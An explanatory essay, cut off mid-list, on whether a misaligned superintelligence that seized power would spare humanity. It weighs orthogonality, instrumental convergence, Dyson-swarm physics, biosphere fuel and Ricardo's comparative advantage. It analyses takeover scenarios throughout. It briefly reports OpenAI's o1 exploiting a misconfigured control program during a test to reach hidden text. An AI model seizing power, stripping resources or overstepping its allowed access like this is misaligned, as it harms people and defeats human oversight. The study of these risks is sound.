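# Would a misaligned superintelligence spare humanity? The arguments from pets, trade and comparative advantage

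## What the question asks, and the ways humans might survive

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans, alone or together, at nearly every task that takes thought. None exists yet. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued for nearly twenty years about how such a system would treat people if its goals conflicted with theirs and nobody could stop it. Many of them expect human extinction. Others think the AI would trade with people, keep them roughly as people keep pets, or leave them alone because Earth is a tiny part of what it could use.

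The question assumes that somebody has built a superintelligence, that its goals came out wrong, and that it has gained power over its makers. How likely this is remains a separate dispute, and a reader who thinks it very unlikely can still ask what would happen next. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree with the AI company Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 2026 was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also rated the risk from Anthropic's July models as low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

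### Misalignment, indifference and takeover

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended and that conflict with human interests. It is dangerous only if the conflict is serious. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a misaligned system that nobody need fear because it places only slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. A dangerous system would have to put far too little weight on the loss of human power, or value something so highly that the amounts it could realistically get would outweigh that loss.

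An indifferent AI gives no weight to human welfare. Some writers count this as misalignment. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes an AI that is misaligned in the sense that it assigns human welfare zero weight and wants, for instance, as many paperclips as possible. The two ideas are better kept apart, since an AI could have badly wrong goals and still care a little about what happens to people. An indifferent AI bears people no malice, but it is dangerous because "you are made of atoms it can use for something else", as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it in a line quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*.

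*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover as misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power against human wishes, and not through deals that they keep. This excludes cases where a human group seizes power with an obedient AI, or where digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

### Why intelligence need not bring concern for people

The standard reply to the natural hope that a much cleverer mind than ours would also be kinder is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The name comes from mathematics, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point can move along one without moving along the other.

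The argument depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for the best plan works in the same way whatever the plan is for. Nothing in the search itself would make a machine that calculates digits of pi change that goal or assess whether people matter more. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

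As Bostrom says, this is a claim about what is possible. He adds that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. So the thesis cannot show that a real AI, trained on human writing and for human purposes, would lack concern for people, but it removes one reason to be confident that the AI would care about them.

Critics dispute that intelligence can be separated from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values pervade evolved intelligence, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, an AI has a decent chance of discovering and adopting them. Neither objection gives humans much assurance. Values that grow out of an AI's own needs could be entirely selfish, and Bostrom had already allowed for objective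 morality, since a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts or be moved by them.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to take energy and matter

An AI that didn't care about people might still leave them unharmed if it had no use for anything they have. The second standard argument concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with almost any other goal. Whatever the AI is trying to do, it must compute, build or protect something, which takes energy and matter. Having more of them usually lets it do more, do it sooner, or be surer that it has succeeded, so it has a reason to get more unless the drawbacks outweigh the gains. People live on a planet full of both, are themselves made of matter, and could interfere with the AI.

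*Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives an early example of a chess robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so its harmless-sounding goal gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

Even an AI with a modest goal could keep finding uses for more resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if it has nothing better to do and using the resources sacrifices nothing else it values. An agent that cared only about one small region of space could likewise use the rest of the cosmos to defend that region. Bostrom adds that the AI would need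 technology that makes expansion easy, and that powerful rivals would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent's utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible, is a sum with one term per region:

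$$U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n)$$

where $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$. Let humans live in region $h$. The agent is indifferent to that region if $U_h$ has the same value whatever state the region ends up in. Now let $u$ be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without drawing on $h$. Suppose there is some course of action in $h$ that pays for itself, as solar panels repay the energy spent on making them, and that the proceeds would let the agent do better than $u$ elsewhere. Then every optimal plan takes resources from $h$. If the agent does care about $h$, and $\Delta$ is the gap in its utility between the best and worst states of that region, the result still holds whenever the total it can reach elsewhere with those proceeds exceeds $u + \Delta$.

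To show the stronger result, that an agent would strip a region and not just take something from it, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world in which each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1. It wants 1s in the regions it values. If those regions contain enough 0s, every optimal plan burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region to which the agent is indifferent. If a plan left two unburned bits there and a 0 in a region the agent values, the agent could do better by burning one of the two and using the energy to flip the 0, so the plan would not be optimal. The inhabitants fare little better if the agent does value their region, because it then sets as many bits as it can to 1 and burns the rest, regardless of what the inhabitants would have preferred.

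The model assumes that utility depends only on the final state of the universe. This assumption matters a great deal for survival, because the model does not cover an agent that cares how that state comes about and would not kill people to improve it.

Thorstad's main objection to the instrumental argument is close to this one. He argues that an agent will not necessarily do whatever it takes to get something that would help it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the instrumental argument. He proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict, even weakly, what an agent with unknown goals would choose in every situation, but he finds that near-absolute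 power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility.

Much of this dispute is about whether an AI would seize power at all, but the question here is whether humans would survive if it did. Thorstad's point still has some force, because an AI ruthless enough to take over might have other values, and some of those might stop it from killing everyone.

### What "spared" can mean

To spare humans is to leave them alive after a takeover, and that covers very different futures.

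In the best survival outcome, people keep a habitable Earth. The AI expands through the solar system and beyond but avoids industry that would boil the oceans or break up the biosphere for material. In the next best, people still live in their own bodies, but in a small sheltered reserve, while the AI uses the rest of the planet. In a worse outcome, people survive as uploads, which are minds run on a computer from brain scans. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person or only a copy. In the worst, the AI alters humans to suit itself, for instance by rewiring their brains so that they approve of it.

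Not everyone would accept this order, since a good life as an upload might be better than a cramped one in a bunker. But from the habitable Earth down to uploads, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the same order when it ranks the options by how much the AI would have to give up. It estimates that keeping people as uploads would take perhaps a thousandth of what preserving Earth would. An AI with only a weak reason to keep humans alive would therefore lean towards the options that most people would like least.

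Some of these outcomes can hardly be called survival. The same notes count an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection. They also count people as dead if the AI has changed them into extremely different people without their informed consent. They define extinction as takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years, even if the AI later simulates some new humans with no connection to those now living.

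### Survival without power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a well-known argument that AI poses an existential risk, which Thorstad lays out in six premises. The last two are that power-seeking AI systems will end up completely disempowering humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe, with no mention of anyone dying.

There are two reasons for counting it that way. First, people who survived a takeover would live on terms they could neither set nor enforce, and they would have no remedy if the AI's goals or circumstances changed. The second and larger reason is the loss of control over the future. Humans and their descendants might one day have settled a great many other worlds, but after a takeover the AI would decide how to use them. Someone who cares chiefly about that long future may find the fate of the people now alive secondary, though it matters a great deal to those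 eight billion or so people. The takeover notes express doubt that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anybody does today.

Others think a future without humans in charge, or without humans at all, might not be a catastrophe. Thorstad mentions the views that creating extra happy people does not make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, and that whatever replaces us might be wiser and more numerous.

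### Five reasons an AI might spare humans

Those who expect some people to survive a takeover appeal to one or more of these:

- Earth is not worth taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute this view to the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would simply leave humanity alone.
- Humans are useful. An AI might gain more by trading with people, or by living off what they produce, than by removing them.
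- Rules or rivals restrain the AI. Thompson models an AI that faces penalties for theft, and another that must compete with other AIs for what humans make.
- The AI cares about humans, at least slightly, whether as people care about pets or in some other way.
- Someone else pays for their survival. The payer might be an alien civilisation that the AI meets or expects to meet.

Some writers recognise fewer ways for humans to survive than are listed here. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recognises only that a superintelligence might find humans useful or care about them. It argues that a superintelligence would soon find better uses for the matter and energy that keep people alive.

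The reasons also differ in what they require of the AI. Care is the only one an indifferent AI would lack by definition. Such an AI could still leave Earth alone because taking the planet was not worthwhile, keep people alive for their work, or accept payment from outsiders. Penalties are a harder case because humans would have almost no power to impose them after a completed takeover. Any restraint would then have to come from other AIs or from rules the AIs had their own reasons to keep.

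## Whether the size of the solar system protects Earth

The argument that Earth is not worth taking has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Earth is a minute share of the energy and matter that a superintelligence could use.
2. An agent with that much at its disposal will not bother with so small a share.
3. So a superintelligence will leave Earth alone.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a version of this argument in 2017, in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*. He pointed out that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and that space is hostile to humans but suits well-designed robots. He thought some AIs would stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understood it, but most would care more about the opportunities elsewhere. Yet in the same essay he expected self-replicating robot factories to transform the solar system and then the galaxy.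 That expansion could take the sunlight Earth depends on even if the AIs had lost interest in Earth.

*The Limits to AIs* makes a more cautious version of the argument, in which AIs stay on Earth. It suggests that there may be an "AI treeline" beyond which expansion would not be worthwhile, because minerals are limited and solar panels work badly in wet tropical forests, at high latitudes and under persistent sea cloud. People might then keep the parts of the planet with less sunlight. But this depends on AIs continuing to get their power from panels on Earth, and weather would not affect solar collectors in space.

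### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches Earth's distance $d$, it has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi d^2$. Earth, with radius $R$, blocks a disc of area $\pi R^2$, so its share of the light is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2$$

With $R$ at 6,370 km and $d$ at 149.6 million km, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Kennewell and McDonald give the same share in *The Solar Constant*. They put the Sun's total output at 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth intercepts about 1.75 × 10¹⁷. Earth's share is still about 10,000 times the 16.8 trillion watts that humanity used in 2013, according to Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015) in *Human domination of the biosphere*.

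So the first premise is true of sunlight but less true of matter, because Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. It would be a significant source for an AI that wanted rock and metal close to the Sun.

### Bernard Arnault's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), Yudkowsky argued against the second premise. He was answering advocates of faster AI development who held that the size of the solar system made superintelligence safe, whatever its goals. He compared a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to Arnault's fortune, comes to $77.18. Arnault could give away that much without noticing, but a stranger who asks him for it should not expect to get it.

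The AI in the comparison has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the energy it collects by the same tiny fraction, so it would have slightly less for everything else it wanted. It has no reason to accept even that loss unless it wants something that lives on Earth.

Yudkowsky stresses that his point is narrow. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but so could someone with far less money, so whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. If he spent his whole fortune on randomly chosen $77 items, he could buy about 2.2 billion of them. Far more than 2.2 billion things cost $77, so any particular one would probably not be among his purchases. Conversely, an AI that wanted people to live would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people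 need 800 billion watts, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

There are two objections to the comparison. Arnault gives to charity, and he might well pay $77 to save a species from extinction. People also already have the sunlight, so the AI would be taking something from them, and many people who would refuse to give money would hesitate to take what others live on. But these objections assume that the AI has some sympathy for people or some scruple about taking what they need. An AI with neither would treat the light on its way to Earth like any other light. The reply therefore defeats the argument from size alone, but leaves open whether a real AI would be that indifferent.

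### How an AI might enclose the Sun

A Dyson swarm is a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought a solid shell would be unstable and preferred a loose collection of objects on independent orbits (Centauri Dreams, *White Dwarfs and Dyson Spheres*, 2015).

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a Dyson swarm might be built to support human colonisation of other galaxies. It assumes that machines could do every step without supervision. Large, light mirrors would focus sunlight on heat engines, which would turn it into useful power and beam it where it was needed. The material would come from Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as large as its orbit, comes to 3.9 kg per square metre, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The mirrors could be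 a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts.

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in about 80 minutes, but the builders can capture almost none of it at the start. So the plan relies on a feedback loop that begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the panels' energy launches material into space, and the rest is used to process the material or is wasted. After five years the material has become collectors in orbit, which send a third of the energy they catch back to Mercury to launch more material. On these assumptions Mercury is gone in 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four. People on Earth would see little change in the Sun for most of that time, then see it go dark within a few years.

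*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticises the plan on grounds of heat. A rough calculation from Armstrong and Sandberg's figures suggests that, if lifting takes a tenth of the energy and most of the rest turns into heat on the planet, Mercury would have to glow hotter than the surface of the Sun to lose most of its mass in four years. The builders could keep the planet cooler by working more slowly, wasting less energy or building a lighter swarm. A film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would use only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, not counting struts and engines. The 31-year figure is therefore a poor forecast, but a swarm built over decades or centuries breaks no known physical law.

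### Leaving a gap for Earth

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the light that Earth receives at one moment. Earth moves, however, and would soon pass out of the beam from a fixed hole. A rigid shell would need a slot all the way round, in the plane of Earth's orbit, as wide as Earth appears from the Sun. That width is an angle of $2R/d$, so the slot's share of the whole sphere is

$$\frac{2\pi \times 2R/d}{4\pi} = \frac{R}{d} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

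This is about 94,000 times the original figure. On the same scale, Arnault's gift rises from $77 to about $7 million.

Collectors that fly separately can avoid most of this loss. They could time their orbits so that the gap moves with Earth, or each could turn edge-on for the short time it spends between Earth and the Sun.

Both figures also treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as Earth. A collector at Mercury's distance that covered any part of the Sun's disc, as seen from Earth, would dim the sunlight reaching Earth. A gap wide enough to leave the whole disc visible from Earth would take up about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere if it moved with Earth, and about 0.7 per cent if it ran all the way round. Most of the light through such a gap would miss Earth, and a second layer of collectors farther out could catch it. So an AI would give up at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's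 light, and it would have to design the swarm with some care to lose no more than that.

The swarm's heat would also be a problem for Earth. Nearly all the energy the swarm uses ends up as heat, which it has to radiate away. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* explains that a complete sphere, seen from outside, glows as brightly as the star within it, but in infrared. A planet outside the sphere would therefore lose its light but keep some of its warmth, which would not save people, since plants cannot grow on infrared. If the AI left a gap for sunlight, Earth would get the swarm's heat as well as its ordinary sunlight, roughly double the energy it gets now. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so this doubling would raise Earth's absolute temperature by about 19 per cent, or around 50°C.

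Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, reached a similar conclusion about a sphere made of solar cells. Life on Earth could continue only if the sphere were larger than Earth's orbit, and even then the planet would warm enough to need some form of temperature control. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would raise Earth's temperature by less than 3°C, but it would generate only 4 per cent of the Sun's power. If that were the only safe design, an AI would have to give up most of the Sun's power to spare Earth.

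Earth would probably need more protection than a gap in the swarm. An AI could point its waste heat away from Earth, or place a screen nearby that reflected infrared and let visible light through. Even a screen with a hundred times the area of Earth's disc would have less than a millionth of the area of Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors. These protections would take few resources, but the AI would have to design them and keep them working for as long as the swarm existed. The second premise is ambiguous, because "not bothering" with Earth can mean leaving it undisturbed or making no effort to protect it. An AI that made no effort to protect Earth wouldn't keep the gap open.

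### Whether the biosphere is worth burning

In a toy model by Soares and Benson-Tilsen, an agent burns the regions it is indifferent to. Soares has argued that a real AI would have reason to burn living things for fuel. The Sun holds vastly more energy, but he argues that the AI can take both, so it would gain from burning the biosphere as long as that yields more energy than the harvesting uses. He said that, as he remembered it, burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

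It is possible to check this. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of studies into a census of all life and found about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, with an uncertainty of 1.7-fold either way. Schramski and colleagues take each tonne of carbon in living matter to hold about 35 billion joules. Together these give

$$550 \times 10^{9}\ \text{t} \times 35 \times 10^{9}\ \text{J/t} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{22}\ \text{J}$$

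Earth intercepts that much sunlight in about 1.3 days. The Sun puts it out in about 50 millionths of a second.

How many days of sunlight match the energy stored in the life on a square metre depends on where that square metre is. Above the atmosphere, sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square metre on a surface facing the Sun, according to NASA Earth Observatory. Averaged over the whole globe, that is 340 watts per square metre, or 29 million joules a day. The biosphere holds an average of 38 million joules per square metre. Life is much denser on land, which holds about 470 of the biosphere's 550 billion tonnes of carbon, according to Bar-On and colleagues. The land average is 110 million joules per square metre, or nearly four days of sunlight. To match Soares's figure of ten days, a square metre would need over 8 kg of carbon. The land average is about 3 kg, so his figure fits dense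 forest but is too high for the planet as a whole.

Whether living matter is worth harvesting for fuel also depends on when the AI gets it. To an AI with a finished swarm, 50 microseconds of output is next to nothing. To an AI still confined to Earth, it would be a large store, equal to about 36 years of humanity's energy use at the 2013 rate. The single square kilometre of panels that starts Armstrong and Sandberg's project would need some 200,000 years to collect as much. But Schramski and colleagues estimate that recoverable nuclear fuel holds about 26 times the energy of all living matter, and nuclear fuel does not have to be felled, dried and hauled from all over the planet. The harvest must also yield more energy than it uses, and more than the machines could gain by doing something else, such as building more solar collectors.

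Fuel is therefore a fairly weak motive for destroying the biosphere, though it might still be enough for an AI with machines to spare. Soares's argument does not depend on this motive, because the biosphere would die anyway once the AI had taken the Sun.

### The cost of waiting

Earth is a tiny share of what an AI could eventually use, but at first it is nearly everything the AI has. Its computers, factories and power stations are here, and its expansion has to start from them. Heat from its industry could kill people in that early period, long before any swarm of solar collectors dimmed the Sun. If factories on Earth released a tenth as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, they would warm it by about 6°C. That much heat is about 700 times humanity's energy use in 2013, and an industry that started at the 2013 level and doubled every year would reach it in under ten years.

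To keep people alive, the AI would have to hold back on Earth and do more of its building elsewhere, which takes time. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats this delay as probably the main drawback, for the AI, of sparing humans. It estimates that keeping people alive in their own bodies would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would probably lose well under a billionth of all the resources it could ever reach. Even preserving a habitable Earth would probably take up less than a billionth, and keeping people only as uploads might take up about a trillionth.

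The notes do not derive these numbers, but Armstrong and Sandberg's work allows a rough check on how a delay translates into lost resources. Because the universe is expanding, a probe that leaves later can never reach as far. Probes launched now at 99 per cent of the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are today about 13.3 billion light-years away. Waiting a year shortens that radius by at most about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the loss is about

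$$\frac{3 \times 1}{13.3 \times 10^{9}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

of everything in reach for each year, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for a month. A month's delay is indeed well under a billionth, and so is a year's.

There is also some evidence that the delay would be short. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a finished swarm could power the launch of probes to every reachable galaxy in about six hours, even with the most demanding rockets they consider. A swarm with 1 per cent of that power would need 25 days and would barely dim the sunlight reaching Earth. So an AI that wanted to reach other galaxies quickly would not have to darken the Sun first. The calculation assumes self-copying machines that weigh 30 grams. If each had to weigh 500 tonnes, a full swarm would need up to 11,400 years to power the launches, and a swarm with 1 per cent of its power could take over a million years longer.

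The loss looks larger in absolute terms. Armstrong and Sandberg count about four billion bright galaxies within reach, so a year's delay loses roughly one galaxy, and a month's delay loses a twelfth of one, or about 20 billion stars if the galaxy resembles ours. An AI that values each extra star as much as the last would consider that a very large loss to accept for one planet. An AI that cared slightly about people might still accept it, depending on how much it valued them relative to the stars.

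An impatient AI would lose far more by waiting than the share of lost galaxies suggests. The notes describe an AI that would lose more than a millionth of what it wants if it waited a month, perhaps because it cares mostly about the near future. But such an AI would also have less reason to fight for control of the distant future, and more reason to accept a deal from humans now.

### AIs that want little

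Everything so far assumes an AI that wants all the energy it can get. If superintelligences were content with a few billion watts each, Earth's sunlight would be safe even if none of them cared about preserving it. That is conceivable, since an AI might have a task it can finish, care only about a small region and the near future, or dislike change.

Yudkowsky first argues that companies would keep building AIs until they had one that works hard at hard problems. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, it would count that as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would carry on, because a hard-working AI earns more. Similarly, some people stop working once they have made a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going.

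Yudkowsky adds that training AIs on hard problems teaches them persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, which was tested on whether it could break into a computer and read a hidden piece of text. The target computer failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control program on the machine running the test, and used it to start a fresh copy of the target with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about pawns but fights for every one because that is part of searching for a win.

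This is good evidence that training produces persistence within a task, but weaker evidence that an AI will want unlimited resources after the task is done. Whether a program keeps seeking more depends on what its training rewards. The Go program AlphaGo often gave away points once it was comfortably ahead, because its training rewarded a win by any margin. But giving away points does no harm in Go when the win is certain, whereas an AI in the real world can rarely be certain it has succeeded, which is why Bostrom's paperclip-maker keeps checking its work.

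The argument from competition also applies only while companies still exist and have the power to build a more ambitious AI. A modest AI that had already taken over could stop them, and might well do so for its own safety. But modest AIs have less reason to take over. An AI that wanted only a solar panel in the woods would not need to seize the world's governments, so the AIs that do seize power are likely to want more than most.

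Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI with modest goals would build successors with modest goals. An agent that accepts any result above some threshold will accept a plan to build a tireless agent that aims for the best possible result, because that plan clears the threshold too. Building such an agent may even take the least effort, just as a very lazy person who could make hard-working genies might find that making them was the laziest option. The same applies to an AI that can rewrite its own code.

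A preference for "good enough" therefore does not rule out building an ambitious successor, but the AI might not choose to build one. Many other plans would also be good enough, including plans that leave the Sun alone, and the argument does not establish how likely the AI is to choose each one. An AI that wanted the world to stay much the same would have a reason to avoid making a successor that would rebuild the solar system. Yudkowsky offered the argument with some hesitation, because he thought technical versions invite people to invent complicated ways around them, and he wanted the simpler points to stand without it.

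He makes a related point about an AI that comes out of training with a hundred different goals. Most of them might be easy to satisfy. But if just one can always be satisfied a little better with a little more energy, the AI has a use for the Sun's whole output, because any energy not needed for the other goals can go to that one. The AI would stop short only if every goal had a limit or some goal weighed against the expansion. This seems a better argument than the one about successors, since it requires only one of the AI's many goals to be open-ended.

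The same reasoning applies to a group of AIs. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* grants that some AIs may not want to expand quickly. But if several AIs hold power and only some of them want to expand quickly, those will do so unless all the AIs agree to hold back or the others fight to stop them. If each of twenty AIs independently had a 90 per cent chance of being content with little, the chance that all of them would be content is only about 12 per cent. The chances would not be fully independent, because companies train their models in similar ways and run many copies of each, which makes it more likely that all of them are modest or that none are. Modest AIs might also join forces against an ambitious one, as countries sometimes do, but they would have to notice it before its head start in energy and machines grew too large. Even if no AI wanted to expand quickly, the notes add,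 people might still die as a side effect of whatever else the AIs were doing.

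## What the law of comparative advantage proves

An AI with a use for all the Sun's energy might still keep people alive if they gave it something worth having in return. That seems unlikely at first, since a superintelligence could do every human job better than humans can. Defenders of the trade argument reply with a famous result in economics, which shows that it can pay to trade even with someone who is worse than you at everything. Their argument runs:

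1. Two parties who give up different amounts of one good to make another can both gain from trade, even if one of them is better at making everything.
2. Humans and a superintelligence would differ in this way.
3. So a superintelligence would gain by trading with humans.
4. So it would keep them alive.

The first line is the law of comparative advantage, which economists regard highly. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam once challenged the economist Paul Samuelson to name a proposition in the social sciences that was both true and non-trivial. According to Morales Meoqui (2023), this law was the only answer Samuelson could think of, some thirty years later. The law is true, but step 4 does not follow from it.

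### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The English economist David Ricardo published the result in 1817, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. His example comes in *On Foreign Trade*, which is chapter 7 in the third edition but chapter 6 in the first, the one that Project Gutenberg reproduces. England and Portugal both want cloth and wine, and Ricardo gives the number of people who would have to work for a year to make them:

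| | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Portugal needs fewer workers than England to produce either good, so in modern terms it has an absolute advantage in both. Yet Ricardo concluded that Portugal would do better to buy its cloth from England.

The reason is opportunity cost, which is how much of one good a producer gives up to make a unit of another. If each quantity in the table is one lot, the 100 people who make a lot of cloth in England could instead make 100/120 of a lot of wine, or about 0.83. The 90 people who would make it in Portugal could instead make 90/80 lots of wine, or 1.125. England therefore has the lower opportunity cost for cloth, which is what it means to have a comparative advantage in it. Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine, because it gives up about 0.89 lots of cloth for each lot of wine, while England gives up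 1.2.

With two goods, neither party can have a comparative advantage in both, because the opportunity cost of wine in terms of cloth is the reciprocal of the opportunity cost of cloth in terms of wine. Even a party that is worse at producing both goods therefore cannot have the higher opportunity cost for both.

Now let $p$ be the number of lots of wine that England gets for one lot of cloth. England gains if $p$ is more than the 0.83 lots it could have made with the same workers. Portugal gains if $p$ is less than the 1.125 lots it would have to give up to make the cloth itself. So both gain whenever

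$$\frac{100}{120} < p < \frac{90}{80}$$

Ruffin gives the general form in *David Ricardo's Discovery of Comparative Advantage*. If one country needs $a_1$ and $a_2$ units of labour to make one unit of each good, and the other needs $a_1^*$ and $a_2^*$, the price of good 1 in terms of good 2 must lie between $a_1/a_2$ and $a_1^*/a_2^*$. Competition keeps the price in this range. If cloth sold for less than 0.83 lots of wine, workers in both countries would earn more by making wine, so nobody would make cloth and its price would have to rise.

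Suppose England swaps one lot of cloth for one lot of Portugal's wine. England gets its wine with the labour of 100 people instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth with the labour of 80 instead of 90. Together they now need 360 people to supply themselves with both goods, down from 390. Ricardo did not do this subtraction himself. Morales Meoqui credits it to the economist Piero Sraffa, who published it in 1930.

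Historians of economics disagree about what Ricardo meant by the four numbers, though the modern law does not depend on the answer. Textbooks have usually taken them as the labour needed for one unit of each good. *On the Genius Behind David Ricardo's 1817 Formulation of Comparative Advantage* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2018) traces this reading to James Mill in 1821. Sraffa and Ruffin took the numbers as the labour needed for the whole quantities traded, as in the calculation above. Morales Meoqui accepts that definition but denies that Ricardo was trying to prove the textbook law. He argues that the numbers illustrate why labour does not determine the relative value of goods from different countries, and that they do not show Portugal was more productive.

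### A human and an AI

Ricardo added a footnote about two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is a fifth better at making hats and a third better at making shoes, and Ricardo suggests that both gain if the better man makes only shoes and the other only hats. The same reasoning applies when the gap is far wider.

Suppose that in an hour a human can make one design or carry out one repair, while an AI can make 1,000 designs or carry out ten repairs:

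| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Cost of one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 design |
| AI | 1,000 | 10 | 100 designs |

The AI is a thousand times better than a human at designing and ten times better at repairing. It gives up 100 designs for each repair it does, whereas a human gives up only one. Both gain if the AI trades the human more than 1 but fewer than 100 designs for each repair.

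At a price of 50 designs per repair, an AI that needs ten repairs can buy them for 500 designs, which take it half an hour to make. Doing the repairs itself would take an hour. The humans work ten hours and receive 500 designs, when they could have made only ten in that time. It doesn't matter to the AI that they took ten times as long as it would have. Ricardo made the same point about America, which had no reason to care how much labour Europeans put into its imports, so long as buying them took less of its own labour than making them. Yudkowsky's example of two invented countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, works the same way. Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns in fewer hours than Sylvania, but when it swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, it saves one hour of work out of 26 and Sylvania saves five out of 50.

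The gain from trade depends on the difference between the two opportunity costs, not directly on the size of the AI's lead. Greater ability can therefore increase the scope for trade or remove it, depending on which task the AI improves at. If the AI became ten times better at designing, each repair would mean giving up 1,000 designs, and it would have more reason to hire humans. If it instead became a hundred times better at repairing, so that it could do 1,000 repairs an hour, each repair would mean giving up one design, the same as for a human, and neither side would gain from trade.

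### What the proof assumes

The law proves that if two parties keep their own labour and resources, and their opportunity costs differ, there is a price at which each ends up with more than it would have had without trade. The law works because either party can refuse a bad price and carry on as before.

The simplest version also assumes that there are two goods, that both parties want both of them, that the cost of a unit stays the same however many they make, and that moving goods costs nothing. Economists have relaxed several of these assumptions without losing the main idea. Four others matter much more when one party is a superintelligence:

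- Each party goes on existing whatever it earns. Ricardo's English workers are there to make cloth at any price, and the example does not mention what they eat. As Yudkowsky puts it, the arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour "just ontologically goes on existing". Ruffin, who admires the law, includes a similar proviso. Every country has a place in world markets, he writes, as long as its real income is "one on which people can survive".
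- Neither party's resources can move to the other, whether by sale or by force.
- The stronger party cannot multiply itself. The better man in Ricardo's footnote has one pair of hands, so an hour he spends on hats is an hour lost to shoes.
- Dealing with the other party costs little.

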